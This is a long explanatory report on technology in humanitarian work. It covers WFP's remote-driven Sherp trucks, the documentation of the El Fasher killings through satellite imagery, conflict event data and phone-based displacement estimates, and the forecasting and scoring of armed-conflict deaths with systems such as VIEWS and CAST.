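Force feedback can help remote drivers. At DLR, Sierotowicz, Weber and colleagues asked people to steer a rover with and without it, both with no delay and with a 0.8-second delay. The feedback made them slower, but they did better close to obstacles. That is probably a good trade-off for a truck in a swamp, where getting stuck wastes far more time than driving slowly.

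Remote drivers also need practice. Hans and Adamy (2025), in *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving*, studied 25 trainees who drove cars around Las Vegas by remote control, with a safety driver in each car. Over 14,292 km, the safety drivers corrected trainees' errors 183 times, or about once every 78 km. Errors were most common during a trainee's first 200 km. Hans works for Vay, the company that developed the remote-driving system.

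That error rate doesn't apply directly to South Sudan, because the trainees drove in daylight, in dry weather and with good mobile coverage, but also in city traffic. Even trained people would still make mistakes driving remotely there, and a Sherp with no one on board has no safety driver to correct them.

If the link fails completely, DLR's Sherp stops automatically. To make such a failure less likely, the team connects the vehicle through mobile networks, satellites and a local radio network, and predicts coverage along the route in advance. The link held throughout the 2024 demonstration, so it did not show how well the automatic stop works in practice.

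Stopping when the remote link fails can be dangerous if another vehicle is close behind. Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, simulated a remote-driven vehicle that loses its link and brakes to a stop in front of another car. They used about 186,000 starting positions from recordings of a city street. When the driver behind took two seconds to react, the cars collided in 49% or 73% of cases, depending on how the simulation modelled that driver. Gentler braking reduced these figures to 19% and 35%, but it requires more clear road ahead. Brettin and colleagues stress that these are not real-world crash rates, since the simulation ignores how often links fail and how often another car is close behind.

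Few vehicles other than another Sherp are likely to follow a Sherp through a swamp. The greater danger is that the Sherp stops. It would drift with the current if its wheels stopped in a river, and on a road under fire it would be stuck with nobody on board to get it moving. WFP would then have to abandon the food or send someone to recover the vehicle, exposing that person to the risk that remote driving is supposed to remove.

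Brettin and colleagues describe a partial remedy that researchers in Munich developed for ordinary roads. The operator always keeps a stretch ahead clear, long enough for the vehicle to stop if the link fails. With a Sherp, the operator would also have to judge whether that stretch is firm, dry and out of attackers' range.

### From next year to 2028

In July 2023 Bernhard Kowatsch, WFP's head of innovation, told Reuters that the agency would test the vehicles without drivers early in 2024. Remote-driven Sherps could then have begun delivering food that year, first in South Sudan.

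The team tested a Sherp in June 2024, driving it remotely over rough ground and, for the first time, through water. But the test took place on a German army training area, and researchers sat in the vehicle to monitor it. According to WFP, the operator was about 500 metres away. At the time, WFP expected field tests in Africa within two to three years, in 2026 or 2027. In July 2026, Wedler told AFP that they would take place in Uganda in 2028.

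Deliveries that seemed a year away in 2023 therefore now depend on a field test due in 2028. The 2024 test suggests that much work remains. A real last leg can be 10 to 100 times as long as the distance between that operator and the vehicle. The demonstration also involved 70 people, which would make little sense outside a test for delivering a tonne or two of food. Kowatsch has called the technology a potential "game-changer", but so far it has been shown to work only in demonstrations.

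### Why DLR wants a human driver

Wedler says that DLR could make the Sherp fully autonomous but argues against doing so in humanitarian work. One reason is that self-driving cars can follow lanes and streets, but where Sherps go, "there are no streets". The other is that desperately hungry people may suddenly surround an aid truck, and Wedler doubts that any algorithm will ever handle that safely.

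Rough ground is a hard technical problem. In *AGT-CV* (2026), a collection of recordings from off-road robots in the northeastern United States, undergrowth and difficult light hid holes in the path, and one robot nearly tipped over in deep mud ruts. A person looking at a camera image could also miss these holes. Better sensors and more training data may solve much of this, and DLR has been working on it. Its *Multi-Sensor Robot for Exploration in Crisis Scenarios MuSeRo* describes a project that used the Sherp as a test vehicle and aimed for "the most autonomous exploration possible". If software becomes better at judging mud than an operator looking through a camera, the state of the ground will be a reason to let the software drive.

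The crowd problem is also partly technical. The vehicle must detect a child beside the wheel and stay still, and sensors on every side might eventually do this more reliably than an operator watching screens. The field is moving too fast to rule this out permanently.

The rest of the problem has little to do with driving. Suppose a Sherp is carrying food to one village when hungry people from another surround it. It could wait, turn back or let them take the sacks. Even a perfect driver who could do any of these without hurting anyone might not know which was right. That depends on who needs the food most, what WFP has promised the first village, and whether turning back might start a riot. Software might one day judge this well too, but it could not answer to the villagers who got nothing, so someone at WFP would have to.

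But that person doesn't have to be the driver. A manager could decide by phone while software steers the truck. An operator in a container can watch the crowd and sound the horn, but an aid worker or village leader on the spot can talk to people and calm them down. Crowds are therefore a stronger reason to have people at the destination than to drive trucks remotely.

Checkpoints raise a similar difficulty. A driver can show papers, explain the load and call someone the fighters trust. Fighters may take a driverless truck covered in cameras, with a drone on its roof, for a spy vehicle. Better driving wouldn't change this, and an operator several kilometres away could help only if the fighters could speak to that person.

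### The case for letting the truck drive itself

Requiring a human driver can also limit where the trucks go. Planners choose routes partly by radio coverage, so they may have to leave out a village beyond it, and an army can jam the signal. These limits can count against relying on an operator, because Kowatsch's main argument for AHEAD is that it should let WFP reach people who would otherwise never have been reachable.

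Staffing is another limit. Feeding 10,000 people on the same sorghum ration would take between 94 and 188 Sherp trips a month. If every trip needs an operator's full attention, WFP may run out of trained operators before it runs out of vehicles. Where people would otherwise get no food, insisting on a human driver could cause more deaths than it prevents.

This argument is strongest where WFP has no other way in. The agency already uses boats and aircraft, and the World Food Programme's *Nepal floods* describes cargo drones that take food to communities cut off by water. It also matters who bears the risk, because remote driving protects a driver who had agreed to a dangerous job, while a fault in an autonomous truck could injure villagers who had not accepted any risk.

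A compromise would be to let software drive where there is nobody to hurt and leave decisions that involve other people to an operator. The Sherp could cross a gap in radio coverage by itself, stop outside the village and wait for an operator to approve the final approach. DLR would have to change its current safety rule, under which the vehicle stops whenever it loses the radio link.

### Who is there when the truck arrives

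In the 2024 demonstration, the people playing the recipients opened the back of the Sherp and took out the sacks of food with no WFP driver there. In a real village, nobody from WFP would see whether the food went to the families on the list or to whoever was strongest. A mother left off the list would have no one to tell, and a sick child might go unnoticed. The section "Rules that require human control" covers the ICRC's commitment to being physically present among the people it serves.

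Local partners could do this work, as they already do at the end of many WFP journeys. But remote driving would then protect WFP's driver while leaving the partner's staff and volunteers to walk out and meet the truck on a road that may be too dangerous for them too.

Remote delivery could bring aid workers closer to the people they serve or distance them further, depending on what it replaces. A Sherp with cameras would bring WFP staff closer to places where the agency now drops sacks from a plane or sends nothing, since an operator could at least see who came for the food. But if it replaced a driver who visits every month, villagers would lose a person they know and can talk to. With budgets shrinking, an agency that owns remote-driven trucks may also be tempted to use them on roads its staff could still travel. WFP could prevent this by restricting remote driving before the first delivery,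 for example to routes its security staff have closed to drivers.

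## Recording violence and displacement from reports, satellites and phones

An aid agency has to know where the fighting is and where people have fled before it can choose a road or a destination. Both are hard to find out in Sudan, where the national army, the Sudanese Armed Forces (SAF), has been at war with a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), since April 2023. On 26 October 2025 the RSF took El Fasher, the capital of North Darfur, after besieging it for about 18 months. Thirteen journalists and media workers went missing in a communications blackout, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How Bloodstains Photographed from Space Brought Attention to a Forgotten War* (2026). A reporter who grew up in the city and had many contacts there could not reach anyone for a whole day. Outsiders had to piece together events from satellite images, videos and a few messages.

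### What the Yale lab saw in El Fasher

The Humanitarian Research Lab at the Yale School of Public Health did much of this work. It started in May 2023 under a US State Department programme and turned down further government money in January 2024 so that it could issue warnings independently, as its director, Nathaniel Raymond (2026), explains in *Written Testimony* to a British parliamentary committee. During the siege the lab published nearly 70 reports, about one every nine days.

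Raymond described the method in an interview with Tuhus, published as *Sudan's Civil War Unleashed Today's Worst Active Genocide, Famine, War Crimes*. It combines several kinds of evidence:

1. Heat. A NASA satellite sensor called VIIRS detects fires. The lab looked for fires in communities where the army had no troops, because a battle was an unlikely cause there and arson a likely one.
2. Close-up images. Analysts examined detailed satellite pictures of the places that worried them. After the RSF entered El Fasher, they saw objects between 1.3 and 2 metres long lying in the streets, many with reddish ground beside them.
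3. Calibration. In 2023 the lab had obtained photographs, taken on the ground, of people killed in the city of El Geneina. By comparing these with satellite images, analysts had learned how to measure a body from orbit.
4. Cross-checks. RSF fighters posted videos of themselves killing people. Analysts worked out where the fighters had filmed them and found that the places began to match the sites in the images.

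Software played a small part by turning the sensor's readings into a map of hot spots, which nobody could do by eye for a region as large as Darfur. But Raymond's account of the method includes no AI. People chose where to look, measured the objects and judged what they were.

VIIRS fire data have a resolution of 375 metres, so they can locate a burning village but not a burning house, and a single hot spot may be a farmer clearing a field. The lab therefore looked for patterns. Radio Dabanga's *Yale HRL* reports the lab's finding that the RSF burned at least 41 farming communities near El Fasher between 31 March and 12 June 2024. These communities had supplied the city with food.

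In December 2025 the lab reported 150 clusters of objects "consistent with human remains" in and around El Fasher. Middle East Eye reports that by 28 November, 108 of them had changed in size, including 57 that were no longer visible, which suggests that somebody was removing bodies. The lab would not say with high confidence that every patch of disturbed earth was a mass grave. About 90 burial mounds appeared in one cemetery in the weeks before the takeover, but Radio Dabanga's *Yale lab 'confirms RSF mass killings and cover-up in El Fasher'* reports that none appeared in the month after it. Since people were certainly dying, ordinary burials had probably stopped.

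This evidence does not give a death toll, because a pile may contain two bodies or 20 and satellites cannot see people killed indoors. Raymond's contacts in the city reported 1,200 dead on the Monday morning and 10,000 that evening, and by Tuesday he could no longer reach them. The United Nations later put the number killed at more than 6,000 in just over three days, according to Associated Press' *At least 6,000 killed over 3 days during RSF attack* (2026). Raymond says that the RSF may have killed as many as 60,000 people in October and November. The longer period explains part of the difference. But the higher figure also draws on media reports and on sources whom outsiders cannot question, so it is much less certain than the finding that mass killings took place.

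Middle East Eye (2025) reported that images taken less than a week after the city fell also suggested that most of its 260,000 civilians were still inside. Few people were arriving in Tawila, the main aid base about 40 km to the west. Either observation alone could have had an innocent explanation, such as people fleeing in another direction, but together they suggested that people were trapped or dead.

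The lab had identified the danger more than two years before the massacre. In July 2023 Raymond told members of the UN Security Council in a private briefing that El Fasher was at risk and recommended sending peacekeepers. He blames governments, including those of Britain and the United States, for failing to act. Nobody can know whether peacekeepers would have prevented the killings, but a lack of information was not the main obstacle.

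### How a killing becomes a line of data

The Yale lab studies a few places closely. To compare districts or follow a war over years, aid agencies use event data, which record the date, place and type of individual violent incidents and, where known, the number of deaths.

Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED) publishes more than 375,000 events a year from over 5,000 sources, including news outlets, reports by aid and human rights groups, local partners and selected social media accounts. Researchers who know the region and its languages go through a fixed list of sources each week and record who did what, where and when. They check their own work, a manager and a final reviewer check it again, and software then checks for formatting errors, according to ACLED (2023).

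The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden uses a narrower definition, recording an event only if an organised group or a government used armed force and at least one person died as a direct result. As Högbladh (2026) explains in *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook*, coders first search the world's news for words such as "kill", "wounded" and "massacre", then consult local media and specialist reports about unclear cases. More than 50 automatic tests check for mistakes such as wrong coordinates, but a person has to make every change to the data.

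Both organisations thus use machines to find and check material and leave the main judgement to people. ACLED is automating more of the work. *Assessing Challenges*, a talk by its head of data collection (Hart, 2025), describes automatic tagging, selective use of AI and software that gathers source texts. In Ukraine, for example, ACLED uses automatically generated tags to mark attacks on energy, health, education and housing (*Methodology*).

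GDELT Cloud, a competitor of ACLED, has automated the whole job. It groups news stories and generates event records from them, following ACLED's categories. This is faster, but Hart warns that such datasets sometimes give up transparency or rigour, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Many killings never reach the news, which is a stronger reason to keep human coders than the need to read articles, since current language models can extract a date, a place and a death toll from a news story. Hart says that ACLED builds direct relationships with local journalists and monitoring groups, who can report incidents that the media leave out.

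Deaths are the hardest part to record. ACLED follows fixed rules, set out in its codebook. The figures in the first row are invented.

| What the sources report | What ACLED records |
|---|---|
| 20 dead in one report, 50 in another | 20, until better evidence appears |
| "Hundreds" dead | 100 |
| "Dozens" dead | 12 |
| "Several" or "many" dead | 3 or 10, depending on the attack |
| 12 dead in three days of fighting | 4 for each day |
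| "Casualties", with no mention of deaths | 0 |

These rules keep rumours and propaganda from inflating the total, but they also lower it. "Hundreds", for example, literally means at least 200. UCDP instead gives each event a low, a best and a high estimate. If both reports in the first row seemed reliable, it could record 20 as the low estimate and 50 as the high, which would show users how uncertain the toll was.

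Early death counts can be far too low, as El Fasher shows. Soon after the city fell, ACLED had recorded 1,545 civilian deaths and just over 3,000 deaths in total across Sudan for October 2025, according to Adnkronos' *Sudan, October sees sad record of civilian casualties, over 1,500 dead* (2025). The UN's later figure for El Fasher alone was about twice that national total. ACLED describes its Sudan figures as a minimum because it counts only reported deaths that it can link to particular incidents. It also corrects old records, and raised its figures for West Darfur after Human Rights Watch published an investigation. By June 2026 it had recorded 52,904 deaths in the war, while other estimates ranged from 20,000 to 150,000, according to the UK Home Office's *Security situation*.

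Researchers can estimate how many deaths nobody recorded by comparing separate lists of the dead. Dahab et al., in *War time mortality in Sudan*, matched names from two surveys and from obituaries on social media. The basic idea works with two lists. Suppose that one has 600 names, another has 500, and 100 people are on both. The second list caught a sixth of the people on the first. If it also caught a sixth of all the dead, the total is six times 500, or 3,000, even though the lists contain only 1,000 different people. In general:

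> estimated deaths = (names on list 1 × names on list 2) ÷ names on both

This assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. If families who post obituaries also tend to answer surveys, the overlap will be too large, which makes the estimate too low. Using such methods, researchers at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine estimated that violence killed over 26,000 people in Khartoum state in the first 14 months of the war. ACLED acknowledges that this is more than it had counted in the whole country.

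### When silence looks like peace

An undercount does less harm if it is the same everywhere, because the worst districts still stand out. The real trouble starts when reporting differs between places or changes over time. In this invented example, a district's only radio station closes at the end of May:

| Month | Attacks that took place | Share reported | Attacks in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
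| May | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| June | 20 | 10% | 2 |

Violence has doubled, but recorded violence has fallen by 75%. An agency that bars its trucks from any road with a recorded attack in the past week would probably reopen roads in June, just as they became more dangerous. A computer model trained on these records, like those behind the forecasts in the next section, could wrongly estimate that violence in the district had fallen.

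A drop in reported attacks in El Fasher, in Darfur, would be very weak evidence of peace. The news site Darfur 24 has been unable to report from the city since the takeover. The RSF controls the city's Starlink satellite internet stations, and people who remain are afraid to talk, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

Högbladh explains that the amount and quality of news vary greatly between regions and periods, so UCDP coders try to even out the coverage by adding local sources where the big agencies report little. This works only if local sources exist. Data providers could also publish a measure of how much reporting came out of each district, so that users could tell whether a district with no recorded attacks had none or just had no news coverage.

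False reports cause the opposite error. EBU Spotlight's *Sudan's 'forgotten war' sparks fake viral content* describes how AI-generated and wrongly captioned material spread online after El Fasher fell, and how journalists used satellite images to check what was real. Satellites need no local reporter, so *Advancing conflict research and response through satellite-derived data* combines UCDP's events with satellite records of fires and destroyed buildings to study attacks on the Rohingya in Myanmar. A satellite can record a burned village that no journalist has heard of, but it cannot show that a man was shot inside his house.

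### Finding damaged buildings

To map destruction, analysts compare images of the same place from before and after an attack, a method called change detection. In its simplest form, a computer lines up the two images and subtracts the brightness of each point in one from that of the same point in the other. If a roof's brightness was 200 before and 90 after, and analysts have set the program to mark any change above 60, it will mark the roof.

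It will also mark many changes that aren't damage, such as moving shadows, soil darkened by rain and harvested fields. Machine learning can reduce these errors. Clouds block the view of ordinary cameras, but radar satellites can see through them. Freely available radar data have made it easier to monitor wars continuously, but according to *Time-series satellite remote sensing reveals gradually increasing war damage*, a study of Gaza, these data lack the detail to separate military from civilian sites reliably.

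People have done much of this mapping by hand. The UN's satellite centre, UNOSAT, mapped the Rohingya villages this way, using images from 31 August to 11 October 2017. Sticher, Wegner and Pfeifle (2023), in *Toward the remote monitoring of armed conflicts*, expect satellite images to matter more as improved machine learning lets computers do more of the analysis.

SKAI, a tool from WFP and Google Research, divides the work of assessing building damage between people and software. People label a sample of buildings in new satellite images as damaged or undamaged, and the software learns from the sample to classify the rest. A local sample helps because collapsed concrete buildings look different from collapsed mud-brick houses.

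A single accuracy figure is a poor measure of how useful a tool for detecting destroyed buildings is. In a city with 50,000 buildings, of which 2,500 are destroyed, a program that called every building intact would be 95% accurate but find none of the destroyed ones. A better program might find 90% of the destroyed buildings and wrongly mark 5% of the intact ones. It would mark 2,250 destroyed buildings and 2,375 intact ones, so more than half of the buildings it marked as destroyed would be intact.

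The second program would still save a lot of time. If an analyst needs 20 seconds per building, checking the whole city takes about 278 hours, while checking only the 4,625 buildings the program flagged takes about 26. Some of those 26 hours go to false alarms, but the analyst can correct them. The 250 destroyed buildings that the program missed are more serious, because nobody will look at them unless the team also checks a random sample of the buildings marked intact.

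### Following people through their phones

Damage maps show where people can no longer live, but not where they have gone. Phone records can help with that. A UN-backed project called DISHA (Data Insights for Social and Humanitarian Action) works on estimating population movement from anonymised records. The general method uses data that mobile operators already keep, since a phone connects to a nearby mast and the operator logs the time and the mast:

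1. The operator replaces each phone number with a code and removes names.
2. Software estimates where each phone "lives", usually from the mast it connects to most often at night.
3. The software counts how many phones have moved from one area to another and passes on only the totals.
4. Analysts scale up the totals to allow for people whom the operator doesn't serve.

Suppose that 4,000 phones on one operator's network are normally near one town at night. After an attack, 1,000 are still there, 2,400 appear near a second town and 600 are no longer on the network. If half the population have phones and 40% of those use this operator, each phone represents five people. An agency would then estimate that 12,000 people have moved to the second town. It could have this number within days, before any survey team could get there.

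The multiplier is the weak point, because it is accurate only if people without phones move in the same way as people with them. Young children, the very poor and many older people have no phone, and in some families only the husband does. Raymond told Tuhus that almost everyone who reached Tawila from El Fasher at first was a woman with children, because the RSF had separated out the men and boys. If many of the family phones had stayed with the men, the usual multiplier would have undercounted the women and children who needed help. Other errors push the estimate up. For example, someone who carries two SIM cards may be counted twice.

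It is also unclear why the 600 phones are missing. Their owners may have flat batteries, new SIM cards or no signal, or they may have died. If the masts fail, every phone disappears from the records at once. In El Fasher, where the network went down as the killing began, phone records could have shown very little about where people went. The method is better suited to a flood or an earthquake that leaves most masts working. Even then, staff need to visit some of the places where people arrive and count the people with and without phones.

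### Keeping the information from attackers

An armed group can use an aid agency's map of where 12,000 displaced people are sleeping to find them, and removing names from the data does not solve this. In El Fasher, RSF fighters executed men and boys whom they accused of collaborating with the army, often because they belonged to a non-Arab ethnic group such as the Zaghawa, according to UN Geneva (2026). Fighters who choose victims this way don't need to know who owns a phone, only that people from a certain town have gathered in a certain village.

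The Yale lab normally publishes detailed images to support its findings. In November 2026, when the army was bombarding the town of El Nahud in West Kordofan, the lab confirmed that strikes had hit residential areas and that many people were present, but withheld the exact locations and the images of the damage to protect civilians, as allAfrica's *Yale Lab Confirms Saf Strafing En Nahud, West Kordofan* (2026) reports. As a result, outsiders could not check the findings. ACLED also limits outside checking when it lists some local partners only as "Undisclosed Source".

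Organisations can limit the danger in three main ways, but each makes it harder to deliver aid. In the phone example, waiting two weeks to release the numbers would make them less useful to attackers, since the group may have moved, but people without clean water can't wait that long. Publishing only a district total would hide which village the group is in, but a truck driver needs to know that. Operators can also leave out very small groups, which are easiest to identify, but those groups may then get no help.

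Restricted access avoids some of this loss by giving a few vetted people the exact, current figures and everyone else a later, coarser version. This is probably the best default for information about where living people are. Evidence of past killings is different because publishing it can help hold the killers to account, although it may still endanger witnesses. Publishing it can also draw attention to a war. The Yale lab's images of bloodstained ground put El Fasher in headlines around the world.

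Somebody still has to decide who gets access to the finished map. Large agencies can usually meet security requirements more easily than a neighbourhood kitchen can, even though the kitchen's volunteers may be the only people close enough to deliver food. Restricting access to the map also doesn't protect the original phone records, which stay with the phone operator. If the government that licenses the operator is fighting in the war, it may be able to demand those records, however carefully the aid agency protects its own copy.

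## Forecasting armed conflict

Forecasters use event data to estimate where conflict will kill people next. An aid agency that knew in March which districts would have fighting in June could move food there before the roads closed. Håvard Hegre's team at the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University in Sweden publishes free monthly estimates of this kind through the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS). In 2025 more than 2,300 users downloaded its forecasts from OCHA's data-sharing platform, according to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026).

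### How VIEWS works

VIEWS predicts deaths in state-based conflict, which means fighting between organised groups of which at least one is a government. Each new set of forecasts covers every month of the next three years. The team produces them in five steps, which VIEWS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* and other project documents describe:

1. Collecting data. UCDP's records since 1990 supply the history of violence, and its preliminary monthly data bring that history up to date. Forecasts made in January use data up to December. The team adds information on the economy, climate, geography and political institutions, as well as ACLED's event data.
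2. Training. Several models learn which conditions tended to come before deadly months. Most of them use decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions such as "Did anyone die here last month?" and "Did anyone die in the next district?" Each chain ends in an estimate, and a model combines the estimates of many trees.
3. Testing. The team holds back the most recent years of data and checks how well the models predict them.
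4. Combining. The version released in early 2023 combined 21 models and gave them all equal weight, as Zakotiansky (2024), in *Explainable Probabilistic Forecasting of Conflict Related Fatalities*, explains. If one model is too high and another too low, their errors partly cancel out.
5. Publishing. For every country, users get an expected number of deaths and the probability of at least 25 deaths in the month. For Africa and the Middle East, they also get figures for squares of land about 55 km on each side, including the probability of at least one death.

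According to lecture slides by Hegre, some of the models split the second step in two. They first estimate the chance that anyone will die, then the number of deaths if anyone does. If the chance is 10% and the estimated toll is 50, the forecast is five deaths.

People make many decisions before forecasting begins, most importantly which deaths to predict. The current model excludes deaths from attacks on civilians and from fighting between non-government groups. The forecast therefore doesn't cover the RSF's executions of civilians in El Fasher.

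VIEWS predicts only state-based conflict, which leaves out more than a third of the people killed in organised violence in 2025. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) puts total deaths at around 244,600. It attributes 94,700 of these to the war between Russia and Ukraine, about 62% of the deaths in state-based conflict, which implies a state-based total of roughly 153,000. The VIEWS team modelled all three types of violence between 2018 and 2021 and plans to bring the other two back.

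The local forecasts also do not cover every country. An aid manager in Sudan can look up a particular square on the map, but one in Pakistan or Ukraine gets a single figure for the whole country. PRIO reports that the database behind the local forecasts has proved very hard to maintain and cannot cover the whole world without extensive rewriting.

### Why forecasters want a range

An expected number of deaths can hide the risk of a major battle, which is what a manager most needs to know. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) compares two forecasts. One gives a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120, an average of 1.2. The other gives a 40% chance of no deaths and a 60% chance of one, an average of 0.6. Both averages are close to one death, but only the first forecast includes the possibility of a major battle.

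A forecaster can instead give a probability distribution, which lists the possible death tolls and how likely each one is. This can be a sample of 1,000 possible outcomes for a country and month. If 700 of them are zero, 250 are between one and 50, and 50 are above 500, the reader can see that the month will probably be quiet but has a 5% chance of catastrophe.

Most conflict forecasts do not yet include a range. PRIO's published figures for 2026, for example, are central estimates only. Its researchers have been developing methods for adding a range, and they organised an international contest to speed up the work.

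### Two other systems

ACLED's Conflict Alert System (CAST) forecasts conflict events instead of deaths. ACLED's *CAST methodology* describes weekly forecasts of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in every province of every country, for each of the next six four-week periods. Event counts can be more useful than death counts to an agency planning truck routes, because 20 ambushes that kill one person each can close more roads than one battle that kills 20.

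CAST also uses decision trees. Its inputs include recent violence, fighting in neighbouring provinces, peace agreements, population and infant mortality. It forecasts provinces and countries separately, so the totals may differ. If the provincial forecasts add up to 90 events and the national forecast is 100, a further calculation makes the smallest changes needed for the figures to match.

ACLED derives a high and a low scenario from CAST's past errors. Suppose the forecast for a province is 50 events, and 95% of earlier forecasts there were between 15 too high and 40 too low. The range would then run from 35 to 90 events. This method works well where the future resembles the past. But a province that has been quiet throughout the record has produced only small errors, so its range will probably be narrow even just before a war starts there.

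Conflict Forecast, built by a team of economists in Barcelona, also uses the text of news articles. Software sorts the words in a large collection of articles into 15 topics, according to which words tend to appear together. Words such as "troops", "border" and "clash" might form one topic. If that topic takes up a growing share of the news about a country, the estimated risk can rise before anyone has died. The method depends on news coverage, which is scarce in a place like El Fasher after its journalists went missing.

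WFP has supported a version that overlays the conflict forecasts on maps of population, infrastructure and services to identify likely loss of access, for instance because fighting has destroyed a bridge or closed a clinic. WFP reports that the Kenyan Red Cross has built the tool into its emergency response and that the model predicts local conflict intensity with 97% accuracy.

High accuracy means little when an event is rare, as in the search for destroyed buildings, and 99% of squares in the VIEWS data have no deaths in a given month. WFP doesn't explain how the 97% figure was calculated. The figure is also for predicting conflict, and a model can do that well without predicting which roads will close.

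### Scoring a forecast

A good score has to take account of the probabilities as well as the most likely outcome. Hegre and colleagues mainly used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which measures how far a forecast's whole distribution was from what happened:

> CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x))² dx

F(x) is the probability that the forecast gave to a toll of x or lower. H(x) represents the actual result in the same form, as 0 for every x below the actual toll and 1 for every x at or above it. The formula squares the gap between F(x) and H(x) at each value of x and adds up the results. A perfect forecast scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

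For example, a forecast might give an 80% chance of no deaths and a 20% chance of exactly 100. F(x) is then 0.8 from 0 up to 100. If nobody dies, H(x) is 1 over that range. The gap between F(x) and H(x) is 0.2, and its square, 0.04, multiplied by the width of 100 gives a score of 4. If 100 people die, H(x) is 0 over the same range, so the gap is 0.8 and the score is 0.64 × 100, or 64.

The table compares this forecast with three others for a place where 100 people die in one month out of five and nobody dies in the rest.

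| Forecast | Score if nobody dies | Score if 100 die | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly no deaths | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Certainly 20 deaths (the true average) | 20 | 80 | 32 |
| 20% chance of 100 deaths | 4 | 64 | 16 |
| 50% chance of 100 deaths | 25 | 25 | 25 |

A forecaster who honestly reports the 20% risk scores best. One who exaggerates the risk to get attention loses points over time, and so does one who plays it down. Predicting the average toll of 20 as if it were certain scores worst, because the actual toll is never 20.

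Large wars dominate the CRPS, which is a weakness for humanitarian purposes. The score is measured in deaths and averaged over all countries. If a model forecasts zero deaths in a country where 50 people die, the error adds only about a quarter of a point to the month's average across some 190 countries. An error of 5,000 deaths in Ukraine can add a hundred times as much. A model can therefore rank highly without ever giving early warning of a small new conflict, which may be what an aid agency most wants.

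Hegre and colleagues added two further scores partly for this reason. One sorts tolls into bands, such as 26 to 50 and 51 to 100, and rewards a forecast for giving a high probability to the band that contains the actual toll. The other is based on the range that should contain the toll 90% of the time. It penalises wide ranges and adds a larger penalty when the toll falls outside the range.

### Why "no change" is hard to beat

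In an earlier VIEWS contest, researchers had to predict changes in the number of deaths. On common measures, most of their models did worse than a rule that always predicted no change. Such a rule is often right because countries usually stay at peace or at war from one month to the next. In 87% of the country-months in the data, nobody died in state-based conflict.

For the newer contest, the organisers calculated how several simple rules would have scored at country level in the past. These are some of the average CRPS values that Hegre and colleagues report:

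| Rule | 2018–2023 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deaths anywhere | 56.8 | 121.0 | 53.5 |
| The latest known month repeats all year | 158.2 | 131.0 | 679.0 |
| Any of the country's past 12 months may repeat | 49.4 | 124.0 | 50.4 |
| Any month from any country in the past 20 years may repeat | 56.2 | 120.3 | 52.7 |

The third rule, which the organisers call "conflictology", was the best overall, but it scored only 13% better than predicting peace everywhere. For every month of 2018, for example, it treated a country's tolls from November 2016 to October 2017 as equally likely (*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, 2025).

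The second rule failed badly in 2023. Its forecasts for that year used data up to October 2022, when the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region was in its last, very deadly weeks, and it projected that month's level of killing across all of 2023. A "no change" forecast is a strong baseline only if it draws on more than one month of data.

In 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the rule that gave every country the same forecast performed best of the four. It did so because it gave every country some chance of a major war, while the conflictology rule relied on the past 12 months. However, it is useless for deciding where to send food because it gives Switzerland and Syria the same forecast.

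Outbreaks in peaceful places are also hard to predict with more sophisticated models, because these too rely heavily on past violence. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) lists results for an earlier version of VIEWS, measured by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case with conflict than to one without. Guessing scores 0.5. A basic model scored 0.63. Adding the history of conflict raised this to 0.89, and adding all the other types of data raised it only to 0.91. The full combination of models reached 0.95.

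Forecasts for a country with no recent violence lack the most informative input and must rely on conditions such as poverty or weak institutions, which many peaceful countries share. If a model flags ten such countries and war breaks out in one, the model has usefully narrowed the search, but nine of its warnings were false alarms. An agency that moved staff and supplies to all ten would probably ignore the next list.

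### The 2023/24 Prediction Challenge

The contest that produced these benchmarks asked researchers to predict a full probability distribution of deaths from state-based conflict for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. The forecasts used data that ended in April 2024, so nobody could fit a model to the outcomes. Thirteen teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts. They also submitted forecasts for 2018 to 2023 as an additional test. The German foreign ministry provided funding for the contest.

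The methods varied widely. Some teams used transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Another team looked for past patterns that resembled recent changes in a country's death toll. A third sorted countries into states of conflict and estimated each country's chance of moving from one state to another.

In February 2025, more than halfway through the forecast period, the conflictology rule led the rankings for both countries and squares, according to PRIO. The model from *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), which estimated moves between conflict states, was close behind for countries. A group of decision-tree models from the University of the Bundeswehr Munich came next for squares. These were interim standings, and a single year dominated by a few wars is a small sample.

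The organisers added the conflictology rule after the contest began, so they did not count it as an official competitor. They credited Simon Drauz and Friederike Becker, who had entered a model based on the same idea from the start.

The conflictology rule can never warn of a new war, because it gives a country with no deaths in the past 12 months a 0% chance of any in the next year. It leads the rankings because most of the score depends on places that are already violent, where the past year is a good guide. For an agency that already works in Sudan, a table of the past 12 months may do almost as well as a complex model. But an agency that wants to know where it may have to open an office next year needs a different tool, and the rankings do little to help it find one.

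### The forecast for 2026

In December 2025, PRIO (2025) published its estimates of deaths in state-based conflict for the coming year. The five highest were 28,300 in Ukraine, 7,700 in Palestine and Israel, 4,300 in Sudan, 2,000 in Pakistan and 1,900 in Nigeria. Ethiopia, Somalia, Syria, Yemen and Burkina Faso made up the rest of the top ten.

UCDP's preliminary data for January to June 2026, which Our World in Data (2026) has processed, cover 39 state-based conflicts. They allow an early check for several countries:

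| Country | Forecast for all of 2026 | Recorded by the end of June |
|---|---|---|
| Lebanon | Outside the top ten (1,200 at most) | 4,365 |
| Palestine and Israel | 7,700 | Fewer than 800 |
| Pakistan | 2,000 | At least 1,506 |
| Nigeria | 1,900 | 1,556 |
| Yemen | 1,300 | 177 |

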